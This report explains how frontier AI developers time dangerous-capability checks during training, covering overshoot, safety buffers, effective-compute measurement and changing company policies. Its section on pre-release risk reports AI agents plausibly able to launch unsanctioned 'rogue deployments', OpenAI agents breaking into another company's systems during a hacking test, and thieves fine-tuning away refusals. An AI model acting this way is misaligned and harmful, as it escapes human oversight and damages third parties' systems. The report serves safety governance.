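# Capability gains between safety checks during frontier AI training

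## Why a training run can pass a danger threshold between two checks

Frontier models are the most capable AI models of their day. The companies that build them, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, test them for dangerous capabilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. Each round of tests is called a capability check. Checks take time and money, so developers run them at intervals, and a model in training keeps improving between checks. It can therefore become dangerous before the next check, which is called overshoot. To prevent this, developers limit the interval between checks and use safety buffers.

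### How developers make a frontier model

A model of this kind is a very large network of simple units. The strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight, and training adjusts these weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers to run them can use the model.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers feed a model billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or audio, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model" with broad knowledge. All later training is called post-training. It includes fine-tuning, in which developers train the base model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards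 good outputs and penalises bad ones.

During training, the software saves copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints. Testers need a checkpoint because the weights keep changing, so any check describes the model as it was when the software saved that copy.

The large companies publish little about the timing of their training runs, but some smaller developers publish nearly everything. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives a timetable for a model that the Allen Institute for AI and its partners trained on about a thousand chips. Pretraining and its follow-on stages took about 47 days. Post-training took about nine more, including about two days of fine-tuning and five of final reinforcement learning. After releasing the model, the team continued its best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days, more than twice as long as all the earlier post-training, and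 got a better model. Olmo 3 is far smaller than a frontier model, but the order of the stages is the same.

Capability rises throughout a training run, but unevenly. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open model for mathematics and search, researchers used the same tests and settings on 54 checkpoints from a single pretraining run, spread between 0.04 and 4.19 trillion tokens (the word fragments that a model reads). Scores on every benchmark were higher at the end than at the start, but they rose at different rates. Over one stretch of the run, the model gained about 7 points on HumanEval, a test of writing code, and nearly 15 on GSM-Symbolic, a test of mathematical word problems, although the GSM-Symbolic figure is based on only 50 questions. This matters for safety because a dangerous capability is usually narrow, and one skill can keep improving while the average score levels off.

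Some of the worrying skills also appear early. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) examined the skills a model needs to act as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps. The study tested checkpoints from five successive pretraining stages of an in-house model. The first two stages contained no examples of agents at work, the third introduced them, and the last two continued with increasingly long texts. Even before post-training began, the tests could distinguish the stages and show which behaviours had changed. A developer who changes the data partway through a run may well change how fast a skill grows, in which case a check made before the change is a poor guide to what follows.

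Post-training adds further capability gains, which Ettinger and colleagues saw at each of its three stages. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent progress across the field has come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing when models are used, and less from model size alone. Developers therefore need to keep checking a model even if they find its base version harmless.

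Constant testing is hard because even ordinary benchmarks are slow. After 36 hours of fine-tuning, the Olmo team spent about 12 more on evaluating, merging and confirming checkpoints. Testing also took a growing share of the team's computing power in post-training, because a model that reasons at length takes a long time to answer each question. A computer can mark those exam-style tests, but a serious check for hacking or weapons skills also needs human experts.

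### Threshold, alert level and buffer

A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous capability at which the developer must have stronger safeguards in place. The first version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) identified the main ways a model could cause harm in a given field, then based its thresholds on the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause that harm. One threshold was the ability to enable an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe cyberattacks, such as those that disrupt critical national infrastructure.

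A danger threshold concerns what a model could bring about in the world, so tests can't measure it directly. Developers instead choose a test result, called the alert level, that they believe lies somewhat below the threshold, and respond when a model reaches that level. The distance between the alert level and the threshold is the safety buffer.

Suppose capability is measured on a scale where the danger threshold is 100 and the alert level is 90, which leaves a buffer of 10 points. The model gains half a point a day. The developer saves a checkpoint for testing every 30 days and gets the result 10 days later, a delay called the evaluation lag. Training continues during this lag.

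| Day | Capability | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74 | The developer saves a checkpoint for a check, which finds nothing alarming |
| 30 | 89 | The next checkpoint tests one point below the alert level, so training continues |
| 32 | 90 | The model passes the alert level, with no check due for four weeks |
| 52 | 100 | The model crosses the threshold |
| 60 | 104 | The developer saves the third checkpoint |
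| 70 | 109 | The result comes back and raises the alarm |

The alarm came 18 days late, even though the developer kept to the schedule and the tests were accurate, because the model gained 15 points between checks and the buffer was only 10.

Lowering the alert level to 85 would have helped here. The day-30 checkpoint, at 89, would have triggered it, and the developer would have known by day 40, when the model was at 94. But this depends on when the checks fall. A model that tests just under 85 raises no alarm, reaches just under 100 by the next check thirty days later, and is at almost 105 when the result arrives. To be safe whatever the timing, this developer needs a buffer of 20 points, enough to cover both the interval and the lag. The alternatives are to check more often or to halt training while each check runs. All of these options have drawbacks, and the drawback of a low alert level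 is that it stops work on models that are still a long way from dangerous.

In real runs, unlike this example, capability does not sit on a single scale or grow by a fixed amount each day. A check may also miss part of what a model can do, because someone with better prompting, better tools or some further fine-tuning could get more out of it. This shortfall, called the elicitation gap, reduces the buffer. If a skilled user could get the day-30 model in the table to perform at 96, the gap would take up seven of the buffer's ten points.

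### The problem as Anthropic stated it in 2023

The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) committed the company to matching its safeguards to the capabilities of its models. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, loosely based on the levels that laboratories use for handling dangerous germs. Anthropic promised to pause training before a model's capability outran the security measures in place, but admitted that the promise would be hard to keep and that there was "a risk of overshooting an ASL threshold when we intended to stop short."

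Part of the problem is that a developer trains one model, then a considerably bigger one, and may have nothing in between to test. Checks during a run could help, but they take effort and their results are hard to interpret. Anthropic noted that a half-trained model has not yet had the fine-tuning that brings out its abilities, and that performance within a run may not rise linearly with computing power. A reassuring score halfway through a run is therefore weak evidence about what the model will be able to do by the end.

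A meaningful test may also require fine-tuning. Anthropic counted a model as dangerous if, at any stage of training, it could do the dangerous thing either immediately or after extra post-training costing less than 1% of the whole training run. The standard was meant to account for thieves, who could cheaply do that much fine-tuning on stolen weights and remove the model's trained refusals in the process. Testers who want to know what a thief would have must therefore do similar fine-tuning themselves, on a checkpoint that the training run has already passed.

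Anthropic addressed this by designing tests that trip at a capability level slightly below the one it feared, to be run at regular intervals of effective compute. Effective compute is the amount of training compute that an unchanged baseline method would need to match a model's performance, so it rises with better algorithms as well as more hardware. Anthropic made the buffer between the test level and the real threshold larger than the interval between tests, so that training could continue during a check. If all went well, a model would just barely trip the test while still a little below the real threshold, and would then be held until safeguards caught up. Google used the same design the next year, with "early warning evaluations" meant to trip whenever a model might reach a threshold before the next round of tests. Both companies also added a rule for testing at set time intervals, since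 fine-tuning and better tools can improve a model without another large training run.

Setting a test to trigger slightly before the danger threshold is a sound design, but it is useful only if the model cannot reach the threshold before the next result comes in. Whether it can has to be measured. Anthropic also conceded that nobody can yet put a true upper bound on what a generative model can do, so the elicitation gap has no known upper limit.

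### Why the crossing matters before release

METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that a powerful model can endanger the public while it is still on the developer's own computers. A single thorough check before launch, which is how regulators treat cars and toys, works when the danger falls on the customer or comes from the customer, but it comes too late to prevent harm that occurs before release.

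Theft is the clearest case. METR pointed out that training is much harder to undo than deployment. A company can end the risk of misuse by outside users by withdrawing a model from the public, but once the weights exist, a thief can take them even if the company never trains the model again. Overshoot is therefore worse than a missed deadline. If the developer's security was adequate for the model at 89 and the model is now at 109, then even after stopping the run, the developer is storing a model it has not prepared to protect.

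The company is probably also using the model already. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) describes companies using their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. For example, Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced skills relevant to cyberattacks, was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* (Acharya and Delaney) adds that such models may be well ahead of public ones in fields like cybersecurity and biotechnology, which makes them attractive targets for theft, misuse and sabotage by capable attackers, including states. Employees could misuse them too.

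The model itself could also act in ways nobody intended. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR judged that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It did not think the agents could make one robust against serious efforts to shut it down, but it expected that to change substantially within months.

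A model can do damage while it is being trained or tested. In much reinforcement learning, the model now runs code and uses tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists frontier runs of this type among the company's highest-risk work because they can combine a strong model, sensitive systems and network access. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a hacking test, and OpenAI then paused some of its training. Because the break-in happened during an evaluation, safety checks need safeguards too.

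On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* reported that, after evaluations over the previous few days, the company could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI had rated earlier models, up to GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than "High", the level below. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra did meet the Critical threshold because, given the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for such risks, requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches a Critical threshold, whatever the plans for release.

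The checks worked in one respect, because OpenAI knew before launch that Astra met the threshold. But 25 days passed between the announcement that OpenAI "cannot rule out" that Astra met it and the announcement that Astra "meets" it, and neither gives the point in training when Astra crossed it. If Astra crossed it well before August, the development safeguards came late, and a test just before release would have come even later.

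To get a warning before a model crosses a danger threshold, a developer has to quantify the interval between checks, the largest capability gain the model could make in that time, and the buffer needed to cover that gain.

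## Measuring the distance between two checks

A developer who plans to check a model at regular intervals needs a unit for those intervals. Calendar time is the simplest, but a model may change a great deal in one month and hardly at all in the next, depending on how many chips are training it. Measuring the computation used in training avoids this problem but misses improvements in training methods, which get more out of the same computation. Effective compute includes both the amount of computation and the gains from better methods.

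### How to calculate effective compute

The calculation starts from a model's loss. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token of a text, and its cross-entropy loss measures how far off its predictions are on average. Developers measure this loss on text they kept out of training, and a lower loss means better predictions.

Loss falls in a regular way as training compute grows. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models of many sizes and found smooth curves, some of them holding across more than seven orders of magnitude. In their fit, loss was proportional to training compute raised to the power −0.050. A curve of this kind is called a scaling law. Their version would eventually reach zero loss, which they knew to be impossible, since nobody can predict every next word of a text. Later fits therefore often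 include a floor:

L = L∞ + a·C^(−b)

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, L∞ is the floor (the "irreducible" loss), and a and b are fitted constants. The reducible loss is L − L∞.

The calculation then has four steps:

1. Train a series of baseline models of increasing size, all with the same method, and record each one's loss.
2. Fit the curve to those points, which gives L∞, a and b.
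3. Measure the new model's loss on the same test text.
4. Solve for the compute at which the baseline curve reaches that loss: C = (a / (L − L∞))^(1/b).

Suppose the fit gives L∞ = 1.70, a = 7.92 and b = 0.05. A baseline model trained with 10^24 operations then has a loss of 2.20, of which 0.50 is reducible. The developer trains a new model with better data and a better method, using 2 × 10^24 operations, and measures a loss of 2.1665. Subtracting the floor leaves 0.4665, and step 4 gives an effective compute of about 4 × 10^24 operations. Effective compute rose by a factor of four, with a factor of two from the additional operations and a factor of two from the better data and method.

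To compare two models, a developer needs only the exponent b and the two reducible losses, because the coefficient a cancels out. The effective compute multiple is the ratio of the old reducible loss to the new one, raised to the power 1/b. With b = 0.05, a 2× increase in effective compute cuts the reducible loss by about 3.4%, a 4× increase by 6.7%, and a 6× increase by 8.6%.

Two models' losses can only be compared on the same text, tokenised the same way. Kaplan and colleagues noted that the constants in their fits depend on vocabulary and tokenisation and have no fundamental meaning. A developer who changes the vocabulary or tokenisation between two models has to correct for the change before comparing their losses.

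### How small errors grow

When b is 0.05, the last step of the calculation raises a ratio to the 20th power, which magnifies any error in the ratio. In the example above, suppose the new model's loss is really 2.1665 but the developer measures it as 2.1615, an error of less than 0.25%. The reducible loss then appears to have fallen by 7.7% instead of 6.7%, and the calculated multiple is about 5× instead of 4×.

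An error of the same size in the other direction gives 3.2×. This mistake is worse for safety, because a developer whose rule is to check at 4× would keep training a model that was already due for a check.

The problem is smaller if the true exponent is larger. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) subtracted a floor of 1.9 from their losses and got an exponent of 0.093. They cite other studies with values from 0.092 to 0.154. The table shows how a misreading of one percentage point changes a true 4× at each exponent.

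| Exponent b | True cut in reducible loss at 4× | Multiple if the cut reads one point too high | Multiple if it reads one point too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.7% | 5.0× | 3.2× |
| 0.093 | 12.1% | 4.5× | 3.5× |
| 0.154 | 19.2% | 4.3× | 3.7× |

The floor is also uncertain. If it were 1.60 instead of 1.70 in the example, the same two losses would represent a 5.6% cut in the loss above the floor, which means a 3.2× increase in effective compute if the exponent stays the same. Refitting the curve with the lower floor would also lower the exponent and remove most of the difference between the two estimates, but only within the range the baseline models cover. A frontier model is usually outside that range, and if its loss is lower than that of every baseline model the developer has trained, its effective compute has to be extrapolated.

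### How Anthropic and Google defined it

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) proposed tracking effective compute through the scaling of model capabilities, measured, for example, by cross-entropy loss on a test set. Loss takes little compute to measure and changes smoothly, so a developer can follow it throughout a run. But it is averaged over many kinds of text, very little of which concerns weapons or hacking.

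By version 2.2, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had tied its measure of effective compute more closely to dangerous capabilities. A K-fold increase now meant an improvement on "relevant task(s)" equal to what the baseline would gain from K times the training compute. Anthropic planned to track this during pretraining on a weighted set of datasets relevant to its capability thresholds, such as coding and science. It called this an open research question and said it might replace the measure. Version 2.2 is no longer in force, and version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July 2026.

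Whether a check is due can depend on how the developer weights different capabilities. Suppose a developer checks every 4×, and a new model's gain is worth 6× on coding and 2× on science. If the developer weights the two equally and averages on a logarithmic scale, the model has advanced by 3.5× and no check is due. If coding counts double, the figure is 4.2× and the developer has to run a check. Version 2.2 did not set any weights.

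In 2024, Google described effective compute as a measure of performance that uses scaling laws to combine model size, dataset size, algorithmic progress and compute. It estimated that a sixfold increase in effective compute corresponds to a model about 2 to 2.5 times larger. Google did not explain how it got this figure, but it is easy to reproduce. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters (a model's adjustable numbers, mostly weights) multiplied by the number of training tokens. If a developer increases both by the same factor, six times the compute allows √6, or about 2.4, times as many of each. The conversion ignores better algorithms, which can raise effective compute without making the model bigger.

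These definitions differ mainly in the performance they measure. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper on how regulators should use compute, Heim and Koessler (2024) argued that effective compute tracks risk only as well as the performance measure it is based on. If that measure is loss, effective compute looks more informative than plain training compute but is only about as good a guide to risk. Benchmarks of dangerous skills are closer to the real concern, but their scores can jump suddenly, and a developer can't fit a smooth curve through a jump. Heim and Koessler concluded that effective compute suited companies' internal use, but advised regulators against it because outsiders would struggle to measure or verify it.

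### The answer depends on the baseline

A single multiple would be a sound unit if a better algorithm saved the same proportion of compute at every scale. A method that halved the compute needed in a small trial would then also halve it in a frontier run, and developers could use any baseline.

Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training small language models with two designs, the transformer used in today's models and the older LSTM it replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target loss and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The transformer's advantage grew with scale because its loss falls faster as compute increases. Most of the later refinements they tested, such as new activation functions and ways of encoding word position, reduced the compute needed by about the same proportion at every scale in their experiments.

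When gains depend on scale, the choice of baseline changes the measured rate of progress. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of modern transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. These models use a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each token. Their algorithmic advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at 2×. The estimate assumes that compute grows 4.1-fold a year. On that basis, a fourfold increase in actual compute would count as 4× against the transformer baseline and about 6.5× against the LSTM one.

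Nobody would choose an LSTM as a baseline today, and these experiments used models of at most 29 million parameters, so the figures for large models are long extrapolations. But the same difficulty will arise whenever a new method has a steeper curve than the previous one. A developer has to name its baseline and keep it fixed, because changing it changes the length of every interval measured in multiples of effective compute. Keeping an old baseline is cautious when the new curve is steeper, because it gives larger multiples and therefore earlier checks.

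Small trials can also lead a developer to underestimate the multiple from the full run, because a method with a steeper curve may show little benefit at small scale. Combining the separate gains of known improvements can lead to an overestimate. When Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the gains of the changes they tested, they got 21.7×, but a model with all the changes gained only 7.9×. Since both kinds of estimate can be wrong, a developer has to measure the loss of the actual model.

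### Why reinforcement learning and thinking time don't fit

All of this concerns pretraining. The usual scaling laws relate performance to pretraining compute, as Heim and Koessler pointed out, so they provide no baseline curve for a model after post-training. Tools and thinking time are a more basic problem. If a developer gives a model a web browser, or lets it reason for an hour instead of a minute, the weights and the test loss stay the same. The formula therefore returns the same effective compute, even if the model can now solve much harder problems.

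One possible remedy is a separate scaling law for reinforcement learning. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip) looking for one. They trained models mostly on mathematics problems and tested them on similar problems held out from training. The share solved followed an S-shaped curve:

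R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets the steepness of the curve. For a model with 8 billion parameters, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run closely predicted the results up to 100,000.

On such a curve, the gain from multiplying compute by a given factor depends on the starting point. If B = 1, a fourfold increase from a quarter of C_mid to C_mid delivers 30% of the total possible gain, while one from 16 to 64 times C_mid delivers about 4%. A developer who checks at every fourfold increase in reinforcement learning compute would therefore find a large change at one check and almost none at another.

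The ceiling causes a worse problem, because it can leave a model's effective compute undefined. Khatri and colleagues found that different training recipes level off at different heights. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer was enough to raise the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Suppose a model trained with the improved recipe scores 0.58. Its effective compute is the amount of compute the old recipe would have needed to reach 0.58, but the old recipe's fitted curve levels off at 0.52, so no amount is enough.

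The choice of test also affects how well early training predicts later results. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter model on 48,000 mathematics problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted two curves to results from the first 200 training steps, an S-shaped curve with a ceiling and a curve that rises steadily with the logarithm of compute. The two curves were often almost impossible to tell apart over those steps. The researchers then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the steady rise, while the one also trained on code began to level off. Predictions held up well for mathematics and for average scores, but were much less reliable for coding and planning.

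This extension covered less than one doubling, so it can't show whether the curves would hold across a fourfold interval. It does show that a modest change in the training data can alter the curve's shape, and frontier developers train on far more varied tasks than these.

Reinforcement learning can also move two measures of the same skill in opposite directions. Cheng and colleagues compared how often a model solved a problem on a single attempt with how often it solved it at least once in 1,024 attempts. The most common result of training, especially in mathematics, was a higher single-attempt rate and a lower 1,024-attempt rate. On a planning puzzle called BoxNet, however, training on mathematics raised both, from 3.8% to 9.9% on one attempt and from 34% to 51% on 1,024. An attacker who can easily test each answer cares most about the 1,024-attempt rate, so a developer who tracks only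 the single-attempt rate could overestimate or underestimate how much more dangerous a model has become.

Anthropic left fine-tuning and tools out of its effective compute multiple and relied on testing at set time intervals to cover them. It explained in 2025 that it used calendar time because it did "not yet have a metric" to estimate the effect of such improvements more precisely, and that it was still looking for a way to combine them with effective compute. A fixed interval at least guarantees that a check happens, but the same three months could include one small fine-tuning run or twenty large reinforcement learning runs.

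### Alternatives to effective compute

A developer who uses a measure to schedule checks has to be able to read it during training. Raw training compute is easy to read because it is the number of operations performed. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its full rated speed. Multiplying by the number of chips gives a rough total. A developer can estimate the figure before a run starts, and an outsider such as a cloud provider can verify it.

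Raw compute does not reflect improvements in method. In the worked example above, the developer doubled its compute and quadrupled its effective compute, so a rule requiring a check at every fourfold increase in raw compute would not yet have triggered one. Raw compute also depends on which stages of training the developer counts. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and at most about 14% in the large cases they knew of. Growth in reinforcement learning compute has weakened that argument. Khatri and colleagues noted that OpenAI used more than ten times as much of it for o3 as for o1.

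Benchmark indices ignore compute and measure what models can do. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research group Epoch AI, which combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The index borrows a method from educational testing that makes it possible to compare students who sat different exams. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, each model has one number for capability, C, and each benchmark has one for difficulty, D, and one for slope, α. The expected score is:

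score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly the score rises with capability. In one of Epoch AI's examples, WeirdML and ARC-AGI had the same difficulty, but a model needed to gain about 35 points on the index to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and about 13 points on ARC-AGI. A rise in a single benchmark score is therefore a poor measure of the distance between two checks. Epoch AI estimates capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the pattern of scores, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

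The index can register gains from reinforcement learning and thinking time if testers let the model use them. It is less suited to safety work because it measures general capability. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its own field, and that developers can inflate scores by optimising for the benchmarks. Scores also shift slightly when Epoch AI adds new data and refits the index, so a developer who sets the interval between checks in index points must also specify the version of the index. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes narrower versions, including one for cybersecurity, that are better suited to capability checks.

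It is also unclear whether a ten-point gain means the same thing everywhere on the scale. Epoch AI holds that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. A forum essay, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, objects that the modelling assumptions determine these intervals, as they do for IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 is not really the same increase in intelligence as that from 115 to 130. If the essay is right, checks spaced a fixed number of points apart could allow a larger real change between them at one end of the scale than at the other.

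METR's time horizon uses a unit that is easier to picture: the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR constructs it. METR assembled 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, and paid professionals to attempt them against the clock. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. Each AI model then attempts the tasks several times, and METR fits a curve on which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

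log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β·log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and α and β are constants fitted for each model. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which p equals one half, which is 2^(α/β). For GPT-4, it is about 4 minutes.

If checks are spaced by a fixed multiple of the time horizon, the capability gain between them can vary. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. They found that difficulty for AI models barely changed between tasks of about 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

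The measurements are weakest for the most capable models, which most need checking. Human times were missing or unusable for 29% of the tasks, so METR relied on expert estimates for those. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. The upper confidence limit for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central estimate. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a single modelling mistake lowered the results for recent models by up to 20%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. A developer who relied on them could not confidently tell whether a model had gone from 20 hours to 40 since its last check.

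## How often developers and regulators require checks

Written rules for when the next check is due use three triggers: a multiple of effective compute, a number of months, or an event such as the release of a new model. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each named a multiple between 2× and 6×. All three later dropped their multiples, and the rules they have published since rely mostly on events and on dates for publishing reports.

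### Compute, calendar or event

A compute multiple requires a check each time effective compute grows by a set factor. Suppose a developer trains a model over 100 days, with effective compute rising evenly from zero to ten times that of the last model it checked. A 2× rule requires checks on days 20, 40 and 80, when the new model has two, four and eight times the old one's effective compute. A 4× rule requires one check, on day 40, and a 6× rule requires one on day 60. If the developer adds chips and finishes in 50 days, the checks come twice as close together. The drawback is that capability gains from tools, thinking time and most post-training don't make the next check come sooner.

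A calendar rule covers every kind of improvement, whatever its source. It is also easy to plan for and enforce, because a developer can book outside experts months ahead and anyone who knows the dates of two checks can see whether the second was late. But in the run above, a three-month rule could let the model reach nine times the effective compute of its predecessor before anyone tested it.

The amount of progress in a fixed period also depends on the pace of the field. A footnote to version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy supposes that in an ordinary year, compute might grow 3× and algorithms might become 3× more efficient, for a 9× increase in effective compute. At double that rate of progress, effective compute would grow 81× in a year. If growth is steady, six months contain a 3× increase in the ordinary year and a 9× increase in the fast one. A developer who checks after a 4× increase or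 six months, whichever comes first, would reach the six-month trigger first in the ordinary year and the 4× trigger first in the fast one, after less than four months. This is a good reason to include both triggers in a rule.

An event can justify a new check even when little compute or time has been added since the last one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) describes a hypothetical case in which the company's safety team discovers a much more effective way of prompting a model. The team redoes its forecasts with the new technique and finds that cybersecurity risk will reach the "Critical" level within six months, once the next model finishes training. A developer that waited for the next doubling of compute before checking again would have less time to prepare.

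A rule that ties checks to events works only if somebody recognises the event. The end of a training run and the release of a model are easy to recognise, but a developer needs some test results to judge whether there has been "a material increase in performance". Release is the easiest event to define, but it comes too late to catch overshoot during the run.

Some releases are also harder to reverse than others, since a company can't recall weights it has published. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that when developers should assess a model depends partly on how reversible its deployment is, the category of risk, and any planned increase in model size. On that view, no single interval suits every model, and a developer planning to release weights or greatly increase a model's size needs a check that one making a minor update may not.

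### The first rules named a multiple

In September 2023, Anthropic became the first developer to commit to a schedule of checks. It promised one after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training runs, and one every three months. It paired the 4× interval with an intended safety buffer of 6×. It also thought that more dangerous models might need more frequent checks, such as one at every 2× increase.

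To keep frequent checks practical, Anthropic let testers begin with a simple test, such as multiple-choice questions, and do a more thorough evaluation only if the model did well. Before each training run, the company would also forecast whether the new model was likely to reach the next safety level, but it did not treat these forecasts as binding.

OpenAI followed in December 2023 with the tightest multiple of the three. It promised to run evaluations "as often as needed to catch any non-trivial capability change" before, during and after training, and specifically whenever effective compute had more than doubled or the company had made a major algorithmic breakthrough. It set no calendar interval for these checks, but its safety team was to report to the company's leadership and board every month. The breakthrough clause was useful because a developer may not know how much effective compute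 a new method is worth until it has trained a model with it, which makes a compute multiple hard to apply.

Google published its first framework in May 2024 and was the most cautious about making commitments. It was "aiming" to evaluate its models at every 6× increase in effective compute and for every three months of fine-tuning progress, and it hoped to have the whole framework working by early 2025. Three months of fine-tuning progress could mean three calendar months, or it could mean as much improvement as fine-tuning usually produces in three months. Under the second reading, evaluations would come sooner when progress was fast and later when it was slow.

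If a model's effective compute grows by a factor of 16, OpenAI's rule requires about four checks, Anthropic's requires two and Google's requires one. Neither OpenAI nor Google gave a derivation for its multiple.

### Anthropic doubles its calendar interval

In October 2024, Anthropic kept the 4× multiple but lengthened the calendar interval from three months to six. It explained the change in a review of the policy's first year, posted on its policy updates page. The most recent evaluations had finished three days late, and the company said the delay had let its teams improve their elicitation (the work of getting a model to show its full ability). It also called the old definition of the interval ambiguous. According to the change log in the current policy, Anthropic had found that a three-month schedule made teams prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing and better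 methods.

The new rule, which Anthropic still used in version 2.2 of May 2025, had two stages. Anthropic first assessed whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have gone through comprehensive testing. This meant that the model had either gained 4× or more in effective compute on automated tests in risky fields or accumulated six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements. A model that met either condition needed a comprehensive assessment. Otherwise, Anthropic required no further testing unless the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, ordered it.

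Anthropic compared each model with the last one it had tested comprehensively, rather than with the model just before it, so small gains added up. If three successive models each gained 1.8×, the total gain would be 5.8×, and the third would need the full assessment even though no single gain came near the 4× threshold.

Anthropic wanted to finish the comprehensive testing and the decision that followed "within about a month" of the trigger. A model that never reached 4× could therefore go about seven months from one trigger to the next full result. If a model tested just below a threshold, the officer could limit further training to less than the usual 4× until stronger safeguards were ready. A developer can use the same idea in any scheme by shortening the intervals between tests as the model gets closer to danger.

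### OpenAI and Google turn to events

The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, doesn't tie checks to a multiple of compute. It covers any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold that existing safeguards don't address. Its examples include every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, an AI agent that substantially advances the state of the art, even if only employees will use it, and a major change in the conditions of use, such as letting customers fine-tune a model. Each of these goes through automated tests before deployment.

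Earlier checks depend on OpenAI's forecasts and threat models (its accounts of how a model could cause harm). If these suggest that a model may pose a severe risk during development, the company will select "an appropriate checkpoint" to test, but it does not specify how many checkpoints or how far apart. The accompanying change log describes twelve key changes, including the removal of two unused risk levels and a lower priority for safety drills. It does not list the end of the 2× rule, which a reader can find only by comparing the two versions.

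OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), its announcement of the new version, that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, "sometimes without major new training runs". It had therefore built automated tests that could keep up, and would use slower, expert-led studies to confirm that those tests measured the right things.

Google had also dropped its multiple by version 3.0, published in September 2025. It now conducts a risk assessment for the first external deployment of a new frontier model, and again for later versions if they show "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". It checks for these with general tests of coding, reasoning and other skills, which it may run when a pretraining or post-training run ends. Using easy, routine tests to decide when a more demanding one is needed is reasonable, but it works less well for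 a narrow, dangerous skill that the general tests do not cover.

Google also reserved the option to run its early warning evaluations more often, or to change the level at which they raise an alert, if the rate of progress suggests that its safety buffer is no longer adequate. Without a stated interval between evaluations, however, outsiders cannot work out how much progress the alert level has to allow for.

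According to Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page, version 3.1 followed on 17 April 2026. In a note added to its earlier announcement, Google DeepMind (2025) explains that the update introduces "Tracked Capability Levels" in certain fields, alongside the existing thresholds.

### Publishing a report and running a check

Anthropic rewrote its policy completely in February 2026, and the July 2026 version contains no compute interval for checks. It does require Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, setting out what its models can do, what safeguards they have and how much risk remains.

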